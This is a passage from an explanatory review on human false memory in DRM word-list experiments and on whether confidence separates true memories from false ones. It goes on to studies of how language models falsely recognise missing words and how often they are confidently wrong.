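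"Remember" judgments are harder to explain by inference, because the instructions asked students to judge only what they had heard. A student might infer from the theme that a word was on the tape, but that is no reason to report a memory of hearing it. Miller and Wolford's students said they remembered 44% of the critical words they had not heard, compared with 3% of the unrelated ones. Miller and Wolford suggested that a student who has just answered "old" sets a new standard for "remember", which may also be looser for words that fit a theme. In their reply, Roediger and McDermott emphasised that people report clear perceptual details of words they had not heard, which suggests that they are not just using the word "remember" loosely.

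The remember rates allow a rough check on the stronger-memory account. If people use one bar for "old" and a higher one for "remember" with every word, the distance between the two bars should be the same for each type of word. In units of the spread in memory strength among unheard words, that distance is 0.65 for unrelated words, 0.72 for related words and 1.03 for critical words. The simplest version of the account, which assumes equal spreads, therefore does not fit exactly, although the figure for critical words comes from only 96 answers and chance could explain much of the difference. The lower-bar account is harder to refute because people could place each bar where they liked for each type of word, so it could fit any three distances.

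Newer work supports a single scale of memory strength with two standards, but does not settle which standard moves. *A Single Dimension of Memory Strength Underlies Semantic and Phonological False Memories* reports data from 227 students in Australia who studied lists of words with related meanings or similar sounds. Related meanings produced more false "remember" judgments and similar sounds produced more false "know" judgments, which other researchers had taken as a sign of two different memory processes. A model with one dimension of strength, and a stricter standard for "remember" than for "know", fitted the results almost perfectly.

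People could still recollect details if they judged words on a single dimension. Wixted and Stretch argued that each decision can draw on both recollection and familiarity, which people combine into one overall strength (*In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, 2004). A false detail about "sleep" could then add to its strength just as a real detail adds to the strength of "bed".

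## When does confidence fail to separate true memories from false ones?

Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, and resolution is whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A person can have one without the other. Someone who says "80% sure" about all 50 of their answers and gets 40 right is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because they are equally confident in their correct and wrong answers. Someone who is 100% sure of every correct answer and 95% sure of every wrong one has perfect resolution, but if half their answers are wrong, their calibration is poor.

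### How often were students right when they were sure?

Roediger and McDermott published enough detail about their first experiment to work out how the average student rated the words on the recognition sheet. The sheet had 12 studied words, six critical lures and 24 other words. For each type, multiplying the number of words by the share that received a given rating gives the average number of words with that rating.

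| Rating | Studied words | Critical lures | Other words | Share of these answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure old | 9.0 | 3.5 | almost none | 72% |
| Probably old | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 23% |
| Probably new | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 86% |
| Sure new | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 96% |

When students were sure that a word was old, they were right about 72% of the time, which is poor calibration if "sure" means "almost certainly right". The ratings still had some resolution. All "old" answers together were 57% correct, but "probably old" answers were correct less than a quarter of the time, so "sure" answers were about three times as likely to be correct as "probably" ones. Confident rejections were the most reliable answers, mainly because the sheet had many unrelated words that were easy to reject.

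The 72% also depends on how many lures were on the test. It would change with a different mixture of studied words and lures, even if students still gave "sure old" to 75% of studied words and 58% of lures.

| Critical lures on the test | "Sure old" answers that would be correct |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% |
| One for every 12 studied words | 94% |
| One for every two studied words (the real test) | 72% |
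| One for every studied word | 56% |
| Two for every studied word | 39% |

A test with all 72 words from the six lists, plus the six lures, would have the mixture in the second row. The real figure would probably be a little lower than the one in that row, because the test would include words from the less memorable middle of each list.

The students' memories and confidence are the same in every row, so a student who is sure that "sleep" was on the list can't tell how likely they are to be right without knowing how many misleading words are on the test.

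### Positive and negative correlations from the same lists

A DRM list has only one critical lure, so each student in that experiment judged only six. Researchers need many more to study how confidence relates to accuracy for lures. One solution is to use lists of words from a category, such as birds, and leave out as many members as needed to use as lures.

DeSoto and Roediger (2014), in *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, ran two experiments with categorized word lists. Confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on three measures for words people had studied, but the correlations were zero or negative for unstudied words from the same categories.

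*Often Wrong but Never in Doubt*, DeSoto's 2011 master's thesis, reports the procedure and results in full. DeSoto took 12 categories and the 20 members of each that people name most often when given 30 seconds to list as many as they can. Among birds, "eagle" ranked first and "raven" 20th. In his first experiment, 44 students at Washington University in St. Louis heard ten words from each category, either the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones. Each word was therefore a studied word for about half the students and a lure for the rest, so any difference between studied words and lures could not come from the words themselves.

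The students then spent five minutes listing American presidents, to clear the last words from short-term memory, and judged 360 words as "old" or "new". A third were studied words, a third were the related lures they had not heard, and a third came from 12 other categories. After each answer, students rated their confidence on a slider from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (entirely confident).

| Type of word | Called "old" | Average confidence when correct | Average confidence when wrong | Correlation across people | Correlation within a person |
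|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 73% | 82.6 | 51.1 | .68 | .73 |
| Related lure | 39% | 55.8 | 62.7 | .23 | −.21 |
| Unrelated | 10% | 62.7 | 52.7 | .55 | .16 |

The last two columns measure different things. For the correlation across people, DeSoto calculated each student's average confidence and accuracy separately for each type of word, then checked whether more confident students were also more accurate. They were for studied words and unrelated words, but for related lures the correlation was .23, which is not reliably different from zero.

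DeSoto measured resolution, the correlation within a person, with a statistic called gamma. Gamma is based on every pair of one correct and one wrong answer by the same student, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. It is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. A gamma of .73 means that the correct answer had the higher confidence in about 86% of pairs. For related lures, gamma was −.21, reliably below zero, so the correct answer had the higher confidence in only about 40% of pairs. For unrelated words, gamma was .16, which was not reliably above zero.

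Researchers can also average everyone's confidence and accuracy for each word and correlate the two, which shows whether the words people are most confident about are also the ones they most often get right. DeSoto reports such correlations from an earlier experiment with Roediger, in which students studied 15 words from each of ten categories but not the five most common members. The correlation was a weak .29 across all the test words, .70 for the studied words, and −.54 for the 50 omitted common members, so students tended to be most confident about the lures they most often accepted by mistake. *Confidence and memory* (Roediger & DeSoto, 2014) reports two experiments with the same kind of lists, in which the correlation for the omitted words was negative with some methods of analysis but not with others.

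The choice of method explains some of the disagreement in this literature. In *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, Roediger, Wixted and DeSoto describe four methods and a hybrid of them. They note that researchers have found positive and zero correlations between confidence and accuracy, and can even find negative ones.

### Why the negative correlation is less strange than it looks

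Every negative figure above comes from sorting the words by whether the experimenter had presented them, which the students didn't know. Among the words they called old, the students were more confident on average about studied words (82.6) than about related lures (62.7). Higher confidence also went with accuracy in the DRM ratings, where "sure" answers, whether "old" or "new", were right about 86% of the time across all 42 words on Roediger and McDermott's sheet, and "probably" answers about 60%.

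Masset and Kepecs, in *Resolving the reversal paradox of memory confidence*, make this argument formally with Roediger and DeSoto's data. They define each word's difficulty as the share of people who judged it correctly. For studied words and related lures, difficulty was fairly stable across the two groups of participants (correlations between the two experiments ranged from .55 to .72). They then compare the confidence ratings with a statistical definition of confidence, the probability of being right given the evidence one has.

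Under that definition, people should be more confident in correct answers and less confident in wrong answers when the word is easier. The data fitted both predictions, with correlations of .37 for studied words that people recognised and −.36 for lures that they accepted. A lure that misleads almost everyone supplies strong evidence for "old", so on this view people who confidently accept it are accurately reflecting misleading evidence. The paper is short, and its difficulty scale comes from the same answers it helps to explain, but the argument doesn't need a separate mental process for false memories.

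Changes to the task helped to different degrees in DeSoto's other experiments. In the second experiment, he left the unrelated words off the test. The 28 students accepted fewer related lures than those in the first experiment (28% against 39%), so the mix of words on a test can change how people answer as well as how many of their "sure" answers are right. The gamma for related lures was still negative (−.13), but students were slightly more confident on average when they correctly rejected these lures than when they accepted them (59.9 against 55.1, not a reliable difference), so the evidence for a reversal in that experiment is weak. In the third experiment, some students received feedback on their answers and then studied the lists again, which mostly eliminated confident false alarms to common category members on the final test.

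### Confidence follows the popular answer

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, had found a similar reversal long before, in a task that required no memory of a list. In 1975 he showed people pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "chou" and "mei", and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% for guesses they rated as wild to 66% for those they rated as reasonably likely to be right.

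People could hardly monitor their knowledge of a language they had never heard, so Koriat suspected that they were detecting something else about the answer. They did better than chance because most of them usually liked the sound of the right answer and chose it. In 1976 he repeated the task with many pairs for which most people chose the wrong translation, and people were more confident in the wrong answers to those pairs. He later called this the consensuality principle: people are more confident in answers that more people choose, so confidence tracks accuracy only when most people choose correctly.

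Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the principle with general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 questions with two possible answers each and rated their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. He included many questions he expected to mislead people. He then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 students gave the same answer, which is more agreement than chance would normally produce.

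| Type of question | Number of questions | Correlation within a person (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | .47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | .04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | −.24 |
| All questions | 105 | .24 |

Students were also poorly calibrated on the questions where resolution failed. On questions that most students got wrong, they were right 23% of the time but their average confidence was 69%. Confidence and accuracy were within three points of each other on questions that most students got right. Students who knew more showed the same reversal as those who knew less, so ignorance or guessing by the weaker students can't explain it.

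Koriat also timed the answers. Students chose the popular answer faster, whether it was right or wrong, and were more confident when they answered quickly. He had them answer every question twice, and they chose popular answers more consistently. Speed and consistency are sensible clues to accuracy on ordinary questions, but people seem to rely on them just as much when a question is deceptive.

*The self-consistency model of subjective confidence* proposes that a person answering a question brings to mind a sample of considerations and becomes more confident the more consistently they support one answer. On this account, confidence is like the confidence level in a statistical test, an estimate of how likely a new sample would be to give the same result. Because people from the same culture draw on much the same considerations, an answer that one person gives confidently is likely to be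 the one most others choose, even if it is wrong.

The principle has held up well in Koriat's own later work. Koriat (2011) replicated it with perceptual comparisons. Koriat (2018) reports 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several domains. Confidence and accuracy were positively related for items that most people answered correctly, and consistently negatively related for items that most people got wrong. When he sampled items ranging from 0% to 100% correct, average confidence was high at both ends and low in the middle. Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, concludes that confidence monitors how reliably a person would make a choice, and is only indirectly a guide to whether that choice is accurate.

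### Deceptive sentences

William Brewer, Cristina Sampaio and their colleagues found the same reversal in memory for sentences. In a recall study, people who had learned that the absent-minded professor "didn't have" his car keys might recall that he "forgot" them. Confidence predicted accuracy well for ordinary sentences but much less well for sentences designed to invite this kind of substitution.

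*Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition* (Brewer & Sampaio, 2006) tested memory for ordinary sentences and for deceptive ones, in which people could easily replace a word with a synonym. People answered correctly on 71% of the ordinary sentences and 31% of the deceptive ones. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence for ordinary sentences was 5.4 when they were right and 4.8 when they were wrong. For deceptive sentences it was 5.0 when they were right and 5.8 when they were wrong, higher than for correct answers to ordinary sentences. The within-person gamma correlations between confidence and accuracy, which Koriat cites, were .26 for ordinary sentences and −.44 for deceptive ones.

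Brewer and Sampaio explain this through people's beliefs about their own memory. For example, people assume that if they can recall a whole sentence, they have recalled it correctly. That is usually true, but it fails for deceptive sentences because people make the substitution without noticing, and the altered sentence seems just as complete. This explanation is compatible with the consensuality principle, but it identifies a particular clue that people use, whereas the principle only predicts when such clues will mislead.

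### Does the account fit DRM lists?

The lure "sleep" seems an ideal case for the principle. When students who heard "bed", "rest" and "pillow" see it on a test, the theme of the list, the ease with which the word comes to mind and any details remembered from hearing "snore" or "slumber" suggest to nearly all of them that it was on the list. If confidence depends on agreement among such clues, it should be high, and higher for students who wrongly accept the lure than for those who correctly reject it.

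The published ratings can be used to test this. The figures below show the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that people gave with the strongest available rating ("sure old" or "sure new"), calculated from the results of Roediger and McDermott and of Norman and Schacter.

| People and type of word | Called "old" | Sure, when correct | Sure, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice students, studied words | 86% | 87% | 36% |
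| Rice students, lures | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| Harvard students, studied words | 74% | 81% | 38% |
| Harvard students, lures | 52% | 44% | 58% |
| Older adults, studied words | 67% | 79% | 55% |
| Older adults, lures | 67% | 48% | 73% |

The Rice students and the older adults, the two groups that accepted most of the lures, were more confident when they were wrong about a lure than when they were right. All three groups recognised most of the studied words, and for those words they were more confident when they were right. Koriat found the same crossed pattern. The figures pool everyone's answers, so they mix differences between people with differences within a person, and the Rice students correctly rejected lures only about 35 times in total.

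The Harvard students fit the principle less well. They accepted about half the lures, so neither answer had a majority and the principle predicts little difference in confidence. But they were 14 points more confident when they wrongly accepted a lure than when they correctly rejected one. The lists differed in strength, and some lures probably misled most students while others misled few. These differences should roughly cancel out, though, because the principle predicts confident wrong answers to the strong lists and confident correct answers to the weak ones.

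The same problem is clearer with DeSoto's related lures. Students correctly rejected 61% of them but were less confident in those rejections than in their false alarms. Koriat (2017) counts Roediger and DeSoto's results as another instance of his pattern. That may be right for the experiments that used the five most common members of each category as lures, but a simple majority rule can't explain a negative gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy when most answers to the lures were correct.

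A likely reason is that "old" and "new" are different kinds of answer, unlike the two options in a general-knowledge question. A person who accepts "sleep" may have a thought, a neighbouring word or a voice to support the decision, while a person who rejects it usually has only the absence of such things. Rejecting a word that fits the list may therefore feel uncertain even when most people reject it. This doesn't apply to words that fit no list. In DeSoto's first experiment, students were if anything more confident when they rejected unrelated words than when they accepted them, and the Rice students were sure of most of their rejections.

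The principle does predict that lists that mislead more people should also make each misled person more confident, which agrees with the differences between DRM studies. In the table above, students who accepted a lure were sure of it more often with Roediger and McDermott's strong lists than with Norman and Schacter's weaker set. A proper test would need to compare false recognition and confidence for each list within one experiment, as DeSoto and Roediger did for category words.

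### How often does memory meet such items?

Koriat's explanation implies that confidence is useful in everyday life because most of what comes to mind is correct. A test full of deceptive questions will make people look badly calibrated, and other researchers have found that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when the questions are a fair sample of a subject. DRM lists are far from a fair sample, because experimenters choose them for how strongly they bring one missing word to mind.

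Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that an eyewitness's confidence is usually a highly reliable indicator of accuracy when investigators use appropriate identification procedures, and they object to courts telling juries to disregard it. This is consistent with the word-list findings, because DeSoto and Roediger advise caution specifically when people have to choose among highly similar events, and a properly run identification is meant to avoid misleading the witness.

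Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, are more pessimistic, based partly on misinformation experiments. In a typical one, people see a traffic accident and later read an account that mentions a yield sign where there had been a stop sign. They conclude that confidence, response times, remember judgments and descriptions have all failed to separate true details from suggested ones once people have accepted the suggestion. For DRM lists, that conclusion is too strong about averages. Young adults in both rating studies were more confident about the words they had heard than about the lures, and so were DeSoto's students with category lists. The conclusion is closer to the truth for a single answer, since the Rice students were wrong more than one time in four when they were sure that a word was old.

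## Do language models falsely recognise the missing word?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can give it the DRM task almost unchanged by putting the study lists in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and then asking whether "sleep" was on one of them. Most models tested this way accept far fewer critical lures than people do, but these errors can become much more common when a model has to answer from a compressed record of the list.

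### Lists that stay in the prompt

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They put all the lists in the first message and then asked about one word at a time in the same conversation. The model answered Z if the word had been on a list and M if it had not. Small changes in wording or layout can change a model's answers, so they used 30 versions of the prompt. They report 12 lists in the main text but print 18 in the appendix.

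The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters, the values it adjusts during training.

| Model | Studied words accepted | Critical lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
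| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The larger model in each family rejected nearly every lure. Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest DRM pattern, accepting a fifth of the lures and none of the other unstudied words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted other unstudied words just as often, so its errors came from a general tendency to answer "old".

De Langis and colleagues say that people falsely recognise 70% of these lures, citing an earlier experiment with the same lists. Their appendix cites the same experiment for a human accuracy of 63% on the lures, which would mean a false recognition rate of 37%. The two rates cannot describe the same result, so the human benchmark is uncertain. All six models have false recognition rates below both human rates.

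OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the only commercial model in the tests described here. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, told it to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, 120 words in all. It then labelled 48 words old or new. In one condition it solved arithmetic problems before the test.

GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, with or without the arithmetic. It also accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. This gap is in the same direction as the human one but much smaller, at six percentage points compared with more than 50 for Roediger and McDermott's students. Cao and colleagues still call the result highly consistent with the human effect. They give no range of uncertainty for GPT-4.1's rates, and with so few lures on each test, chance could account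 for much of the gap.

They also tested two smaller open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which recognised every studied word and rejected every lure. These results are weak evidence that the models never make the error, because each comes from a single run. A model that accepted 7% of lures, as Llama 3.1 8B did in a study by de Langis and colleagues, would reject all eight lures on a test more than half the time.

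In the broadest comparison, *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 psychological tasks, including the DRM task, on 54 open models from 23 families. They compared the DRM results with data from people in an earlier study. Without a warning about lures, people accepted lures 46 percentage points more often than unrelated new words. The average gap for the models was 16 points, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 24. Lures therefore mislead these models on average, though much less than they mislead people. The average gives equal weight to every model, from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to any particular one.

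### Why reading a list is easier than remembering it

Roediger and McDermott's students heard each list once and were tested from memory, whereas a model with the list in its prompt still has access to it during the test.

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to look up information from text they have already processed. For each piece of text, the model stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. It compares a question with every stored key and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. If the question is about "sleep" and the list contains only "slumber" and "doze", no key on the list matches exactly, which gives the model direct evidence that the word is missing. The partial matches may be why some smaller models still accept the lure.

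Arithmetic between study and test makes the test harder for people because it gives their memory of the exact words time to fade. It doesn't affect a model in the same way, because it only adds text after the list, which is still in the model's context.

A verbatim record doesn't prevent every false recognition, though. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 facts, each pairing a made-up object code with a made-up location code. Some codes appeared in one fact and others in as many as 20. The test mixed the real pairs with false ones that joined an object and a location from different facts. Like "sleep", a false pair had never appeared, but it was familiar because both of its codes had.

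GPT-4.1 accepted 17% of the false pairs when each code had appeared in one fact and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It accepted 97% to 99% of the real pairs in both cases. False alarms also rose during the test, from 13% in the first 280 questions to 65% in the last 280. Each question and answer lengthened the text the model had to consult, so Cao and colleagues could not separate the effect of a question's position from that of text length. De Langis and colleagues found no such decline in performance in their DRM conversations, which were much shorter. DRM lists of a few hundred words may be too short to cause many errors in a model that can look back at them.

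### Answering from a compressed memory

Some newer models, called hybrids, combine attention with a recurrent memory. Attention uses a store that grows with every word the model reads. The model also updates the recurrent memory as it reads, but that memory has a fixed size, so it can only hold a summary of a long text.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the two memories separately. They had a model read a list normally and saved both memories, then restored one and reset the other to its empty state before asking the question. Many public versions of these models ignore a restored recurrent memory without giving an error, so the researchers first checked that restoring it changed each model's output.

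The researchers used DRM lists of eight to ten words. For a list beginning with bed, rest and pillow, they asked, "Was the exact word 'sleep' in the list?" In a neutral control, they asked about a word unrelated to the list to test whether the model was simply inclined to answer "yes". In a second control, they put the target word on the list to test whether the model could recognise a word that was there.

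With both memories, all six models rejected essentially every lure and every unrelated word, and recognised at least 97% of the words on the list. The table shows how often they answered "yes" with only one memory.

| Model | Recurrent only, lures | Recurrent only, unrelated words | Recurrent only, words on the list | Attention only, lures | Attention only, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
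| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 11% |

With only the recurrent memory, the first three models accepted 45% to 89% of the lures and at most 10% of the unrelated words, so most of their false "yes" answers depended on the theme of the list. With only attention, they rejected nearly all the lures.

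Afendulev and colleagues are more cautious about Falcon-H1-7B, whose results they describe as a broad tendency to accept absent words rather than a clean effect of association. With attention alone, the model accepted more than half of the words that were not on the list, whether or not they fitted the theme. With recurrent memory alone, it also accepted unrelated words more often than any other model tested. Its recurrent memory still made it accept lures 81 points more often than unrelated words.

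Results from the two largest models also weaken the contrast, though Afendulev and colleagues ran each of them once, compared with three times for the others. With attention alone, both accepted about 30% of the lures. With recurrent memory alone, Qwen3.5-27B accepted only 29%, but it also missed half of the words on the list, so its recurrent memory seems to have held less usable information about the list.

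With recurrent memory alone, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 98% of the critical words that were on the list and 87% of those that were not, close to the 97% and 81% accepted by Miller and Wolford's students. A second test suggests that much of the model's success with words on the list also came from the theme. Afendulev and colleagues used lists of compound words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", which had no single theme, and asked about "sunlight". With recurrent memory alone, Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 53% of the compounds that were on the list, and Qwen3.5-9B only 27%. The two kinds of list differ in other ways, but the drop would be hard to explain if the recurrent memory had kept the individual words.

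The models also made errors like the recombination errors described for people. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of the compounds whose two parts had both appeared in other words. It accepted 18% when only the first part had appeared and 5% when only the second had.

In other tests, the models had to look up a value in a short dictionary or name the item at a given position in a list. With recurrent memory alone, the four models that Afendulev and colleagues tested most thoroughly never gave the right answer. This resembles what fuzzy-trace theory describes when a person has lost the verbatim trace of a list but kept the gist. Afendulev and colleagues instead compare it to the distinction psychologists make between explicit and implicit memory.

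The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because a hybrid model is trained with both memories working together and resetting one puts it in a state that never occurred in training. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could cause some of the errors. To address it, they combined the attention memory of one text with the recurrent memory of another, so that neither was empty. The models answered with facts from the first text in the language of the second, which supports the idea that the two memories have different functions. The researchers did not repeat this test with the DRM lists.

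Training may also have put little pressure on a hybrid's recurrent memory to keep exact words, since attention already does so. Models with only a compressed memory can recall at least some items on similar tasks, so they might reject more lures than the hybrids did with attention switched off.

### Text embeddings and the 55% figure

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, BGE-large, to test whether similarity in meaning is enough to produce the DRM effect.

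Ray Barman and colleagues encoded the words of all 24 published lists and their critical lures. The encoded lures were close to the studied words and far from unrelated words. The researchers classed every word with a similarity score above a cut-off as "old", and counted it as a false alarm if it had not been on the list. At a cut-off of .82, no unrelated words were false alarms, but 14 of the 24 lures were, a rate of .583.

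Ray Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55%, citing Roediger and McDermott's 1995 paper, and conclude that the two are within 3.3 percentage points of each other. They do not say whether the 55% refers to recall or recognition, but in the 1995 paper it is the rate of false recall in the second experiment. The embedding test is closer to recognition, and the students in that experiment falsely recognised 72% to 81% of the lures, which is 14 to 23 points above the embedding result.

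Even the corrected comparison is rough. With only 24 lures, the uncertainty range around .583 is about .39 to .76, which includes both 55% and 72%. The rate also depends on the cut-off, which works like the criterion in signal detection theory. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 11% of the ordinary words from lists they had not heard, whereas the embedding model's cut-off excluded every unrelated word. A looser cut-off would probably also let through more lures. Ray Barman and colleagues did not choose the .82 cut-off to match the human figure, but they describe it as a convention with no special theoretical status.

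The experiment shows that a system that judges words only by similarity in meaning will tend to accept critical lures. This is nearly guaranteed, because researchers choose the words in DRM lists for their relation to the lure. Ray Barman and colleagues suggest that human false memories come from a similar geometry in the brain. A matching error rate is weak evidence for that, because many mechanisms could produce the same rate. The model also did not study a list, and its positions for "bed" and "sleep" reflect only how people use those words in general.

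The result matters more for systems that use embeddings as a long-term memory. Such a system could retrieve a note about bedtime when someone asks whether they mentioned sleep. It can check the exact words only if it also stores the original text, as many do.

### Confidence and detail

None of these studies reported how sure a model was about a critical lure or asked a model for details of a word it had wrongly accepted. De Langis and colleagues built their software to record the probability a model gives to an answer, but they report only accuracy for the DRM task. Afendulev and colleagues recorded only "yes" or "no" answers. Hou and colleagues collected confidence ratings only in a separate general-knowledge quiz.

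Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, come closer. They gave six open models word pairs drawn from DRM lists. For some pairs, each model copied a second word the researchers supplied, and for others it made up the second word itself. Each model later had to say where each word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the questions came after a whole block of pairs, the models correctly identified 66% of the supplied words and only 48% of their own. Without feedback, the figures were 76% and 38%. The models often attributed their own words to the user, which is the same kind of mistake as attributing one's own thought of "sleep" to the tape. After Ranjan and colleagues allowed for other factors, whether an answer was right did not predict the model's confidence in it. Confidence depended most on which model gave the rating.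 None of the words was a critical lure, so these results do not show how confident a model would be about "sleep", but they do show that a model's confidence ratings can carry little information about the source of a word.

Cao and colleagues' experiment with made-up codes gives a rough idea of confident false recognition when the text is still in the prompt. They compared the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to "old" and "new" for each pair. When each code appeared in 20 facts, GPT-4.1 on average favoured neither answer for false pairs, but the scores varied widely. If the scores were spread roughly evenly around the average, GPT-4.1 gave "old" a probability above 98% for about a quarter of the false pairs. For the average real pair, that probability was above 99.9%, so the probabilities still separated real pairs from false ones on average, much as people's confidence ratings separate studied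 words from lures.

Researchers could apply the same measure to critical lures in a hybrid model restricted to its recurrent memory. Asking for details helps a little with people but would probably help less here. The four main hybrid models could not correctly name the word at any position in a list from recurrent memory alone, so they would have little real detail to report about "bed" or "sleep".

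## What do the findings imply for hallucinations that a model is sure of?

In most of the DRM tests on language models, the word list stayed in the prompt. People usually ask models questions without supplying the relevant text, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago. "Chicago" is therefore strongly associated with Obama, as "sleep" is with the list words bed, rest and pillow.

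A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer that expresses doubt should count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it should not, because "I'm not sure, but maybe Chicago" prompts the reader to check, unlike a plain "Chicago". They surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination. All but one thought such research should separate confident errors from expressed doubt, but only four said their own did.

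### Three measures of a model's confidence

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the answer itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used the probability of the answer's first token, skipping words such as "The answer is". They also measured how far that probability was above that of the second most likely token. These measures need access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

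Anyone can measure stated confidence by asking the model to rate how sure it is from 0 to 100. A variant is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the reply "True". The model generates a stated percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, so the percentage may not match the probabilities the answer came from.

The remaining measure is agreement. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, using a setting called temperature to let chance affect its choice of words, and group the answers by meaning. They often summarise the groups as semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if they all differ in meaning.

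Researchers usually report how well each of these measures separates right answers from wrong ones as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. AUROC measures resolution, like the gamma correlations in DeSoto's experiments. If there are no ties, a gamma of .73 equals an AUROC of about .86, and a gamma of −.21 equals about .40.

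### How often are models sure of wrong answers?

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three small open models on questions about financial documents. Each model answered every question eight more times, and an answer counted as confident if all eight agreed. Qwen3-8B gave unanimous answers to 82% of the questions and unanimous wrong answers to 19%, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate (60% correct, against 70% for Qwen3-8B), but only 5% of its answers were unanimous and wrong. On a second set of financial questions, 4% to 7% of each model's answers were unanimous and wrong.

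Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for confident errors on facts that the models could recall. They kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put some text in front of each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students were taking a test. The models then got some of the questions wrong. The researchers set each model's confidence threshold at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it.

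The rate depends partly on the prompts, which the researchers chose because they cause errors. The Alice and Bob version also contained deliberate spelling mistakes and told the model that guessing was better than not answering. But the confident errors were not random, since for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the two versions shared 27% of them, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes them follow requests, were more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability above .5, while about a fifth of the tuned version's had a probability above .9.

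Tests of larger, more recent models mostly use stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories as agents, which can take several steps before answering. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%), and below 50 for only 15. Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, the share of very confident errors fell to about half.

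The same model can perform very differently across tasks. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on that test and two others. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), they had to work out the age of an answer's author.

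| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions as an agent | Nearly all answers stated at 90 to 100 | Answers spread over more of the scale |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | Average confidence within 0.1 points of accuracy, and 8.5 points higher when right | Average confidence 5.7 points below accuracy, and 9.3 points higher when right |
| Identifying an author's age | No correlation between confidence and accuracy (−.02) | Weak positive correlation (.12) |

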